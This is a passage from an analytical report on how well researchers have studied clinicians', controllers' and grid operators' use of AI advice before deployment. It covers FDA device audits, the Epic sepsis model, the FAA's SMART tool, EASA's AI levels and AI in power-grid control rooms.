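Missing information is the main weakness of all these counts. The FDA says that the public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. Windecker and colleagues handled this well by separating the 218 devices whose summaries stated that there had been no clinical study from the 180 whose summaries gave no information either way. The radiology audit did not make this distinction, so its 8% is best read as the share of devices with publicly documented user testing. Some of the other 661 probably had user tests that the summaries omit, though a manufacturer with a favourable reader study would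 have little reason to leave it out.

The 8% figure also covers very different kinds of device. A program that sharpens an MRI image gives the radiologist no finding to accept or reject, and triage tools rarely need a reader study for clearance. The share tested with people is presumably higher among programs that mark or score a suspected tumour, where a user who trusts the output too readily could do the most harm, but the audit gives no figure for that group.

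Reports of harm also provide little evidence of how clinicians respond to AI advice. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events in the FDA's database, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 of the 691 devices they studied. Forty devices had been recalled a total of 113 times, for reasons that included flipped images, wrong radiation doses, short battery life and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Few of these reasons involve the clinician's response. Karraz and Shahin worry about oversights that follow when software marks nothing, but these would probably never reach the database.

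In the audit by Windecker and colleagues, 30% of recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. This difference does not establish that testing prevents recalls, because the recalled devices were also more likely to include hardware, which can fail for reasons that a study of diagnostic accuracy would never detect. Two thirds of them combined software with hardware, compared with about a quarter of the rest.

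### Whether only three devices have been tested on patients

The figure of three has attracted the most attention. Cajas Ordóñez told the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*) that his team had expected thin evidence but had not expected three. The paper's title says that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", which is a stronger claim than the method supports.

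The team found its trials mainly by collecting registration numbers from the devices' 510(k) summary pages. A manufacturer writes its summary for the application, before the device goes on sale, so trials that begin later usually don't appear there. Many trials run by independent researchers don't either. The team also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission", but abstracts can easily omit a product's commercial name. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically look for unregistered studies and could not read every summary in full.

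The other audits show how much a search for registered trials can miss. Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for 12 of 1,357 devices. Lin and colleagues, who made up to three searches by hand for each device, found them for 272 devices in a smaller set of 691. The two counts measure different things, because the second team accepted any paper that analysed a device's performance, while the first counted only publications from the registered trials. Still, treating the first count as the size of the literature would understate it by a factor of more than 20. The radiology audit found prospective tests for 33 devices in FDA summaries, but the search for registered trials found them for only three radiology devices.

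Lin's team also found three devices with patient outcomes, but they counted outcomes that manufacturers had reported in FDA summaries. They too would have missed anything that happened after authorisation, so the match does little to confirm the figure.

The clearest omission is probably the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which ran in Sweden. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite its 2023 results in their introduction as an example of AI that already guides radiologists, and the software it tested, Transpara, has FDA clearance. Yet their table of the 34 trials includes none that took place in a single country outside the United States, so MASAI is missing from their count unless it is the one trial whose location they could not determine.

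The MASAI trial measured how well radiologists and software performed together in the radiologists' ordinary work, which most studies leave out. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine screening to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, the software scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. These radiologists could see the score and, on suspicious images, the software's marks.

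Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. More detection is not necessarily better, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, address this with a count of interval cancers, those found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by this measure, which was the trial's aim, but not enough to show that it was better.

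An interval cancer is one that screening missed in a real patient, so it is much closer to harm than a radiologist's accuracy on stored scans, though it is still not a death. Abulibdeh's team might reasonably classify it as a measure of accuracy, in which case MASAI would add to the 34 trials and leave the three unchanged. The result also applies to one product in a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. American clinics usually use one radiologist, so the saving in work does not carry over, and the effect on missed cancers might not either.

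A 2025 audit by Antonissen and colleagues gives a better idea of how much published research exists. They reviewed the literature on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe, updating an earlier review of 100 products. They searched for papers on each product listed in an independent register, so they could find studies that appeared after certification. The share of products with any peer-reviewed evidence rose from 36% in 2020 to 66% in 2023. The share with evidence beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, such as effects on clinicians' decisions or on patients, rose from 18% to 31%.

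These figures are far higher than 0.2% and were improving, but they are far from reassuring. A third of the products on sale had no peer-reviewed evidence, and more than two thirds had no evidence of what happened when clinicians used them. Only 16% of the papers had a prospective design, a slightly smaller share than before. The European products are mostly programs that analyse images, whereas the American list includes scanners, so comparing the two percentages directly would be unfair to the American devices.

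It would be unreasonable to expect a trial with patient outcomes for each of the 1,357 entries. A new version of a program that measures brain volume does not need a study of mortality, and if 20 entries are versions of five products, five good trials might be enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Ordinary devices use the 510(k) pathway too, so much of the gap may come from how the United States regulates devices in general. Patients would face the same uncertainty in that case, but the remedy would differ from one for a problem specific to AI.

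The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. For three devices, the FDA's public documents and a search by name led to a registered trial whose main measure was a patient outcome. More devices than that have been tested this way, but nobody has counted them. The total would have to be hundreds of times higher than three before most clinicians could expect to find such a trial for the tool they are using. In AuntMinnie, Cajas Ordóñez advises clinicians to ask the vendor for the trial's registration number, its main measure and who was excluded from it.

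### A sepsis alarm in use before independent tests

All of these audits begin with the FDA's list, so they leave out Epic's sepsis model, the best-known case of a tool that was widely used before it was independently evaluated. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model to search a patient's record for signs of sepsis and produce a risk score, which a hospital can use to trigger an alert. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that more than half of US hospitals deployed it. A safer figure is "hundreds" of hospitals, which comes from the researchers who first evaluated the model on a large scale.

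That evaluation, by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, when the model was already in wide use. It covered about 38,000 hospital stays, of which about 7% involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and would have raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. In 1,000 stays, roughly 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 180 patients, but only about 23 of them would have sepsis. Around seven in eight alerts would therefore be false, and about 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

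Staff are likely to learn to ignore the alarm, as Parasuraman and Riley would have expected. To take clinicians into account, the researchers who evaluated the model also counted the sepsis patients whom an alert could have helped. These were patients whom the model flagged and whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. There were 183 of them, or 7% of the sepsis cases. In the rest, the model either missed the sepsis or flagged a patient whom doctors were already treating.

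Epic objected to the threshold, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases. In 2022 the company revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This was a sensible response to the finding that a model can perform much worse in a new hospital than its developer reported. But each hospital may then have a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

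A second Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, found a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests, the order goes into the record that the model uses, so what looks like a prediction can partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. When the researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Their records dated from 2018 to 2020, so the result applies to the original version of the model, not the revised one.

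The Epic model was not on the FDA's list during these years. In 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through a De Novo request, so it evidently regards at least some such software as a medical device.

This delay was mostly avoidable. Wong's team used records that hospitals already keep and needed no new technology or long follow-up. Any large hospital with the model and a few analysts could have done the same work before switching on the alerts, and perhaps some did so privately. In the 2023 hospital survey, nearly four in ten hospitals with predictive models reported no local check of accuracy. Measuring how nurses and doctors respond to the alerts is harder than checking accuracy, and neither Michigan study did it. A hospital needs that information before it can say whether the alerts get patients treated sooner.

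## Aviation: strict certification and a long human factors tradition

A regulator must approve new equipment before a manufacturer can put it into an airliner, and human factors researchers have worked with pilots and air traffic controllers for decades. A lag between research and deployment is therefore least expected in aviation. If certification keeps a tool out of service until good evidence exists, deployment is slow but does not get ahead of research. But certification applies to aircraft and their equipment, and much of the AI now used in aviation runs on the ground, where other checks apply.

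### AI in service in late 2026

Aviation has no single public list of AI tools like the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices, so any account of what is in service has to start from individual tools and will miss some.

The best candidate for AI in the cockpit is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, dates from the 1980s and follows rules that engineers wrote. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar called TCAS safe but prone to false alarms. For ACAS X, engineers gave a computer a model of how aircraft move and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. The computer worked out in advance which advice had the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results as a table.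 It is debatable whether ACAS X counts as AI, because it does not learn from examples as an image classifier does.

It is also unclear how widely ACAS X is used. *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (Bianco) says that commercial aircraft have carried it for years, but the Lincoln Laboratory page described it in July 2025 as still being tested. Both may be right, because ACAS X is a family of systems with versions for airliners, helicopters and drones. A survey by Katz and colleagues (2025) includes it among the systems that regulators have validated and accepted.

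ACAS X only gives advice, but pilots have to follow it within seconds, even if a controller has told them to do something else, so they have no time to check it. Its safety therefore depends on work done beforehand, including millions of simulated near misses. Certification does the most here to delay deployment until there is evidence.

In air traffic control, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a much newer tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. SMART then recommends route and schedule changes, which FAA staff must review. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories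 (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, had similar help earlier. In 2021, Alaska Airlines adopted Flyways, a route-planning program from Air Space Intelligence, which now supplies SMART. In maintenance, airlines use machine learning to predict which parts will soon fail, for example through Airbus's Skywise platform. A prediction can lead to an earlier repair, but mechanics still have to do the inspections in the approved maintenance programme.

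AI also helps analysts look for hazards in records of past flights. NASA (2024) reported that its machine-learning methods were being added to ASIAS, the system that the FAA and airlines use to monitor operational safety. In early results, the methods found 11 safety events, including a loss of airspeed as a pilot raised the nose too slowly on take-off, which existing methods do not regularly detect. They also raised 35 false alarms, about three in four of the total. That rate would be intolerable in a cockpit but may be acceptable to an analyst who has time to check each alarm.

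All these tools advise people, but only ACAS X has to go through aircraft certification. The others are mostly further from immediate danger, which is a good reason to regulate them less strictly. However, lighter regulation also means that a tool can go into service without anyone publishing evidence on how people use it.

### Nationwide in seven weeks

The FAA's rollout of SMART shows how quickly deployment can happen. The agency extended it to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and on 10 November to all 22 centres that control traffic en route between airports. The nationwide expansion came after 50 days, although members of Congress had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first.

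In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the project (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. The group included Representative Don Beyer. Earlier that month, Graham (2026) had reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of Beyer's worries. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace.

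*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, after the expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated SMART. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. As political opponents of the administration, they have an interest in finding fault with it, and the FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly without showing them the results. The FAA's air traffic organisation has its own procedure for changes to the airspace system, and the *ATO SMS Manual* (FAA, 2026) covers who may accept a risk and who must approve the safety documents, so a tool outside certification is still subject to some review. But outsiders evidently could not tell whether anyone had completed that review for SMART, since the lawmakers had to ask.

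The FAA regulates aircraft that companies build and fly, but it runs American air traffic control itself, so there it has to check its own work. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded that the agency's existing powers were generally enough to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control. Those powers do not determine how rigorously the agency will examine a project that its own leaders are promoting.

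The published results are about efficiency. By 10 November SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, though the tool covered only a few regions at the time.

SMART sends its suggestions to the FAA's command centre, which can forward them to local controllers (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*). If the controllers accept a reroute, it goes to the airline, which can accept or decline it. The one figure on how people respond to the advice comes from Delta Air Lines, which told Hurt that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%.

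Accepting 50 of the 58 suggestions does not show whether the controllers relied on them appropriately. They could have reached that number by refusing the only eight poor suggestions, or by accepting most suggestions with little scrutiny and refusing eight good ones because they were busy. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge the quality of each suggestion independently of the controller's decision.

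The danger of a poor suggestion is hard to judge. Several people can refuse it, often well before the aircraft reaches the affected airspace, and controllers can change the route again later. But the controller might check the suggestion less thoroughly, assuming that the command centre has looked at it carefully, and the dispatcher might make the same assumption about the controller.

A planning tool can also affect safety without controlling any aircraft. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) warned that automation may increase traffic density and make airspace more complex by moving flights off standard routes. A reroute that saves one flight ten minutes could add to the load on a controller who is already busy. SMART uses staffing and capacity data, so it may well relieve busy controllers instead. Measuring controllers' workload before and after the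 rollout, rather than only the time and fuel saved by rerouted flights, could show which effect it has.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI into levels by how much of the task it leaves to the person. The levels come from a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA rulings.

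| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Presents information | Decides and acts | Software that highlights aircraft on a tower camera |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Supports a decision, for instance by suggesting an action | Chooses and acts | A suggested reroute |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks the person assigns | Directs and monitors it, with full authority | Software that handles routine radio calls on request |
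| 2B: collaboration | Works on a shared goal and can propose a different approach | Shares some authority with it | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts | Can override it | A drone fleet with a human supervisor |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts | Cannot override it | An aircraft with no pilot on board or on the ground |

SMART would probably be level 1B if the European scheme applied to it, and ACAS X arguably would be too. This shows a limitation of the scheme, whose levels describe who has authority but not how much time that person has to use it. A planner considering a reroute for tomorrow and a pilot hearing an order to climb are both receiving advice, but only the planner has time to check it.

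Under the human factors part of EASA's guidance, developers have to consider what explanation users need and when, and how the system will warn users that it is outside the conditions it was designed for. For human-AI teaming, the guidance also covers how the person and the AI keep a shared understanding of the situation, how they communicate, and how the design helps people avoid, notice and recover from errors. The demands increase with the AI level.

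In *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that EASA's requirements are still general and ask how to turn them into specific standards and measure compliance. For example, a developer could easily show that an explanation appears on an air traffic controller's screen within two seconds, but this would not show whether controllers who read the explanation reject more of the AI's wrong advice.

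EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The public had three months to comment. The proposal sets out a general framework that responds to the EU's AI Act and prepares for AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming (levels 1 and 2). Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it includes guidance on human factors. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. In Waller's timetable, the current phase of this work runs until 2027.

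Europe is thus writing the rules for the more ambitious systems before they arrive. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA expected pilot assistance and teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners only around 2050. Regulators can still ask for the missing research before these systems enter service.

### What the FAA asks for

The FAA, the American regulator, has concentrated on how to establish that the software itself is safe. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. This is difficult because conventional assurance methods assume that someone designed the software's behaviour. Engineers write a requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, and test that code. Training sets the millions of numerical values in a neural network,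 and nobody can identify which of them fulfil a given requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that traditional design assurance will not be enough.

This problem remains unsolved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report, describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to employ and certify them with confidence. The work behind the report ended in September 2024, but the report is dated June 2026. The models it considered may well have changed in that time, so slow publication alone can cause research to fall behind.

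The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Fixed systems are easier to assure because the version in flight is the one engineers tested. The agency also wants to introduce AI gradually and use data from service to find deficiencies quickly, but unlike EASA, it set no dates.

To assess how crews use a system, the FAA can rely on older rules that apply whether or not the system contains AI. Since 2013, its standards for large aircraft have required manufacturers to show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the installed equipment, and that the design helps them manage the errors they will inevitably make. Manufacturers usually provide some of this evidence by testing the equipment with pilots in a simulator. A cockpit AI would therefore be tested with users, unlike many of the devices the FDA clears through its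 510(k) process.

A planning tool in a control centre falls outside these rules but under federal policy on the government's own use of AI. A White House memorandum from 2025 lists AI in traffic control systems among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its effects and train its operators. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued its own policy on internal AI on 26 August, less than four weeks before SMART went live. Lawmakers asked whether the department had classified SMART as high-impact. If it had, the agency should have records of tests and training that it could publish.

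### Controllers and AI in the simulator

Aviation has the means to test such tools early. The FAA (2012) used a human-in-the-loop simulation at its own human factors laboratory to investigate two proposals for high-altitude airspace, including "generic" sectors meant to make moving controllers between areas easier. Those proposals concerned procedures, not AI, but the method would suit SMART. Researchers could give controllers realistic traffic, mix some bad reroutes in with the good ones and count how many of the bad ones they accept.

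Hilburn, Westin and Borst ran a related experiment for *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014). Sixteen professional controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. They later saw the same conflicts again, disguised, along with advice they believed came from automation. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster, but they still rejected them about a quarter of the time.

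Rejection is therefore a poor guide to whether advice was bad, which makes the Atlanta figure even harder to interpret. The experiment is limited as evidence about AI because the advice came from people, and a real system might produce stranger solutions. The advice was also workable, so the experiment measured disuse and could not show how often controllers would accept dangerous advice.

In another simulator study, Aricò and colleagues (2016) used AI to monitor the controller. Twelve student controllers wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. An algorithm estimated their mental workload and switched on extra automation when the estimate was high. This happened mostly in heavy traffic, and workload fell when the automation was on. The method is a clever way to avoid giving people help they do not need. But the participants were students, and workload is only a surrogate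 for safety. Controllers who feel less burdened may be safer, or they may be paying less attention.

Both experiments put people in realistic situations before any product existed, as early research should, but they could not show how licensed controllers respond to a working AI after months of mostly good advice from it. Older cockpit experiments on automation bias are relevant to that question, though they tested simpler automation.

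### What the reviews found missing

Yiu and colleagues provide the broadest recent count. They searched one large database for work that applied AI to aviation safety, added papers from citations, and reviewed 175 studies. Of these, 93 were about flight operations, 54 about accidents and incidents, 25 about air traffic control and three about both flight operations and air traffic. Annual output had reached 46 papers by 2024.

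The reviewers found a critical deficiency in research on human-AI interaction. Most researchers had built a model for pilots, controllers or investigators without examining how those people would adapt to it or work with it. One example is software that predicts a hard landing. Many papers stop at the prediction, which is of little use unless the pilot also knows what to do about it.

The 175 studies also include 59 that used AI to assess people, for instance by detecting fatigue, distraction or high workload. In one, a language model classified workload from eye movements with 87.3% accuracy. Researchers have paid much less attention to how well pilots and controllers can monitor AI than to how well AI can monitor them.

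The selection rules explain some of this imbalance. Yiu's team included a paper only if it presented an AI model and applied it to improve safety or analyse accidents, which favours papers by model builders. They also excluded papers that only proposed ideas. A study of how controllers respond to simulated advice, such as the one by Hilburn and colleagues, might not qualify because it contains no AI. The review is therefore good evidence that model builders neglect users, but weaker evidence that nobody studies users.

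The practical limitations that Yiu and colleagues report are harder to explain away. Studies that assess human performance usually have 10 to 30 participants, because active pilots are hard to recruit, and many investigations use simulators instead of real flights. In 23 of the papers, the researchers called for data from real operations. Yiu and colleagues also consider it an open question how operators respond when the AI's recommendation conflicts with their own judgement. This is probably the most important question for safety, because the operator's response determines whether a human check catches the AI's mistakes.

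Ali, Thinh and colleagues (2025) reviewed air traffic management in *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems* and found that systems combining human and AI abilities still had limited use there, because the stakes are high and AI can behave unpredictably. Mussi and colleagues similarly describe teams of controllers and AI as a long-term goal of Europe's air traffic research programme. When these papers appeared in 2025, there were few studies of controllers using AI in daily work, largely because there was little such AI to study. With SMART, there is now such AI to study in the United States.

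The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2026), the third report in a series that Congress requested, also suggests a gap in the data. It examines how people contribute to safety and treats the work of pilots, controllers, mechanics and others as a measurable part of the safety system. It recommends better workforce data and new kinds of safety analysis, so that the industry can learn from successful performance and act before the usual indicators get worse.

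This matters for AI because accident and incident reports mostly record failures. If a controller notices that an AI-suggested reroute leads into a storm and declines it, there is no incident to report. An analyst who looks only at incidents will miss both the AI's mistake and the controller's contribution. An organisation that cuts staff or training after the AI improves may then remove a safeguard it never measured.

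### Where research lags

In the cockpit, research does not clearly lag behind deployment in maturity. Researchers have published many models for pilots, while the FAA is still working out how to certify systems that learn from data. Most of the research concerns products that nobody can use yet. The main exception is ACAS X, which was tested extensively. Certification also delays tools that would prevent accidents.

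It is harder to judge whether there are too few studies. The reviews found little work on how people interact with AI, but their searches could also have missed studies that use the word "automation" instead of "AI".

The research lag is clearest in what studies measure and in tools that certification doesn't cover. SMART is in use across the United States, but the public evidence on it consists of time and fuel figures and one airline's count of accepted suggestions. The tool is only a few months old, so it is too early for long-term results. However, the FAA has simulators, a human factors laboratory and thousands of controllers. Before September, it could have tested how controllers respond to bad suggestions and published the findings, but no certification rule required it to.

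The consequences are probably small so far, because SMART works well ahead of the flight and people can refuse its advice. They could grow, because the FAA plans to use SMART for more tasks, including coordinating schedules and trajectories before departure, and staff who have seen hundreds of sensible suggestions may check the next one less carefully. The easiest way to check whether this is happening is to record every suggestion, whether each person accepted it and why, and then have experienced controllers review a sample without knowing what their colleagues decided.

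## Energy: control rooms, power grids and nuclear plants

Most AI in the energy industry is used outside the control room to forecast demand, rank repairs and search documents, and people usually have hours or days to check its output. A few grid operators also use AI in the control room, where staff may have only minutes to judge its advice, or may see its decisions only afterwards. Misplaced reliance on AI could do the most harm there.

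### Forecasts, repairs and documents

Electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first, as Wilden reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026). Uneven output and the inability to audit it have limited wider use. One expert quoted there said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Without such records, a company would also struggle to study how its staff use the tool, because it could not compare the AI's advice with what people did.

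The published results are mostly about money. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that two American utilities saved $20 million through better dispatch (choosing which power plants to run) and up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasts. Like the fuel savings from the FAA's SMART tool, these figures do not show how often staff overruled the software, or whether they were right to.

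PJM, a large American grid operator, uses AI to review requests to connect new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes a tool that checks, for example, whether a developer has shown that it controls the site. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says AI could help with tasks such as outage planning and operator training, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

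The main AI tools in nuclear power search documents. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for American plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA uses regulations and industry guidance to answer plain-language questions, and finds reports of relevant past events. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted. Adoption is moving fast, although that figure does not measure how much the plants use the AI.

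A related Atomic Canyon product searches a plant's own procedures and maintenance history. Diablo Canyon in California installed it in 2024 to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. The time saved is valuable, but an engineer who no longer reads the documents loses a chance to notice what the answer left out.

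*The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes active errors, which contribute directly to an accident, from latent conditions, which can lie dormant for a long time. Misplaced reliance on a search tool would usually create a latent condition. For instance, an engineer might leave a known fault out of a maintenance plan, and nobody would find out until a pump failed months later. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. The assistant would bring the company's software closer to decisions about a plant in trouble.

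Some AI in oil and gas already adjusts equipment itself. In 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that its AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The benefits it reported were again mainly savings, this time in energy and chemicals.

The table compares these uses with two kinds of control-room advice and with automatic balancing of the grid. The times are rough.

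| What the AI does | Time to check | Likely result of a wrong output that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand | Hours to days | Too little generation on standby, or money wasted on too much |
| Ranks repairs | Days to months | A failing part stays in service |
| Searches documents | Minutes to days | A mistake enters a repair plan and appears later |
| Advises on tomorrow's overloads | Hours | Operators start the day with a poor plan |
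| Advises on an overload now | Minutes | A line disconnects and others may follow |
| Balances supply and demand automatically | None before it acts | Extra cost, or an imbalance that other reserves must cover |

### AI in the grid control room

TenneT, the transmission system operator that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to deal with congestion. Congestion occurs when lines cannot carry all the power that would flow through them. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission system operator's control room. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to redirect power by changing connections inside substations, which costs little compared with paying power stations to alter their output. *GridOptions tool*,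 a paper on the first version, also mentions faster responses and solutions that operators had not used before.

GridOptions shows several options with the evidence for and against each. Its developers hope this will draw on operators' expertise and reduce both overreliance and underreliance. The idea is reasonable because comparing four plans requires thinking about their differences, but a busy operator could simply pick the plan at the top of the table.

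The Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid went further and gave AI a real-time task (Swissgrid, 2026). Generation and consumption must stay equal at all times. When they diverge, the control room activates control energy to make up the difference. The company's AI tool, the Optimizer, at first advised operators on this. They were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought interns into the control centre to help, which increased its use. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the Optimizer into an autopilot that selects and activates control energy by itself. Operators regularly check the results.

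Parasuraman and Riley would have called the early period disuse. Making the tool automatic ended the disuse by taking the decision away from the operators. This may have been sensible, because the company says they lacked the time to analyse all the data and could not always find the cheapest solution. But the project's stated goal was to maximise the usage rate, which, like the acceptance figure for SMART in Atlanta, does not show whether the advice was right. The company's account includes no figures for errors or how often operators step in. The operators also get less practice at a task they may have to take over on a difficult day, as Bainbridge warned.

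Few other grids seem to have reached this point. A study for NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that only a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of using machine learning to choose switching actions. More tools are being developed. The US Department of Energy is funding AI to support grid operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), from the French grid operator RTE, proposes AI agents that set up and run grid simulations under human supervision. It outlines an evaluation with practitioners but does not report one.

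### An overloaded line

A power line gets hotter as it carries more current. The metal expands, the line sags, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too, and the cascade can end in a blackout. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that any single element could fail without overloading another, which engineers call the N-1 rule.

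Suppose a power line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts, but a failure elsewhere has pushed its load to 1,150, and it will disconnect in 15 minutes. An AI assistant recommends opening a switch in a nearby substation, which would reduce the load to 950. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in under three seconds and waits for the operator to confirm one, so computing them need not use much of the 15 minutes.

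The operator has to check more than the figure of 950. The switch might push a neighbouring line to 99% of its limit, so that one more failure would overload it. A repair crew might be working at the substation. The AI may also have used DC power flow, a simplified calculation that ignores voltage problems, so its advice can be right about the overload and still be unsafe. NESO's study found that DC power flow is good enough for thermal overloads, and that the full AC calculation is still too slow for use within the day.

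Mussi and colleagues define a last time to decide for each action, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. In this example, the operator might have three choices:

| Action | Time it takes | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Open the recommended switch | 3 minutes | Minute 12 |
| Have power stations change their output | 10 minutes | Minute 5 |
| Disconnect some customers | 2 minutes | Minute 13 |

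The operator has five minutes to check the AI's advice, rather than the apparent 12, because after that it is too late for the power stations to help. An operator who rejects the switch at minute six must find another switching action, follow advice they believe is bad, or cut off customers. They could ask the power stations to start changing output while they check, but this costs money and may turn out to be unnecessary. An operator whose managers want to reduce such costs therefore has a reason to trust the AI before finishing the check.

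To find out how operators handle this, researchers could use the kind of simulator test suggested above for SMART, with some bad recommendations among the good ones. They would also need to record what the operators looked at and when, because a log of decisions cannot show whether operators checked a recommendation before accepting it. The main measure should be the state of the grid afterwards, including whether it could withstand another failure. The same operators should also handle comparable cases without the AI.

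Researchers have difficulty choosing how many bad recommendations the AI should give in an experiment. If ten operators handle 20 cases each and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they will see about two bad recommendations in total, which is too few to measure how they respond. Raising the error rate to 20% would produce about 40, but the operators would soon become more suspicious than they would be at work. A long run of good advice before the first bad recommendation would be more realistic, but it would take more of the operators' time.

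### What the 2025 paper on critical networks offers

Mussi and colleagues' perspective article in *iScience* sets out what AI should do in control rooms for power grids, railways and air traffic, but it does not report an experiment. Its scenarios came from a workshop with the French and Dutch grid operators, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service.

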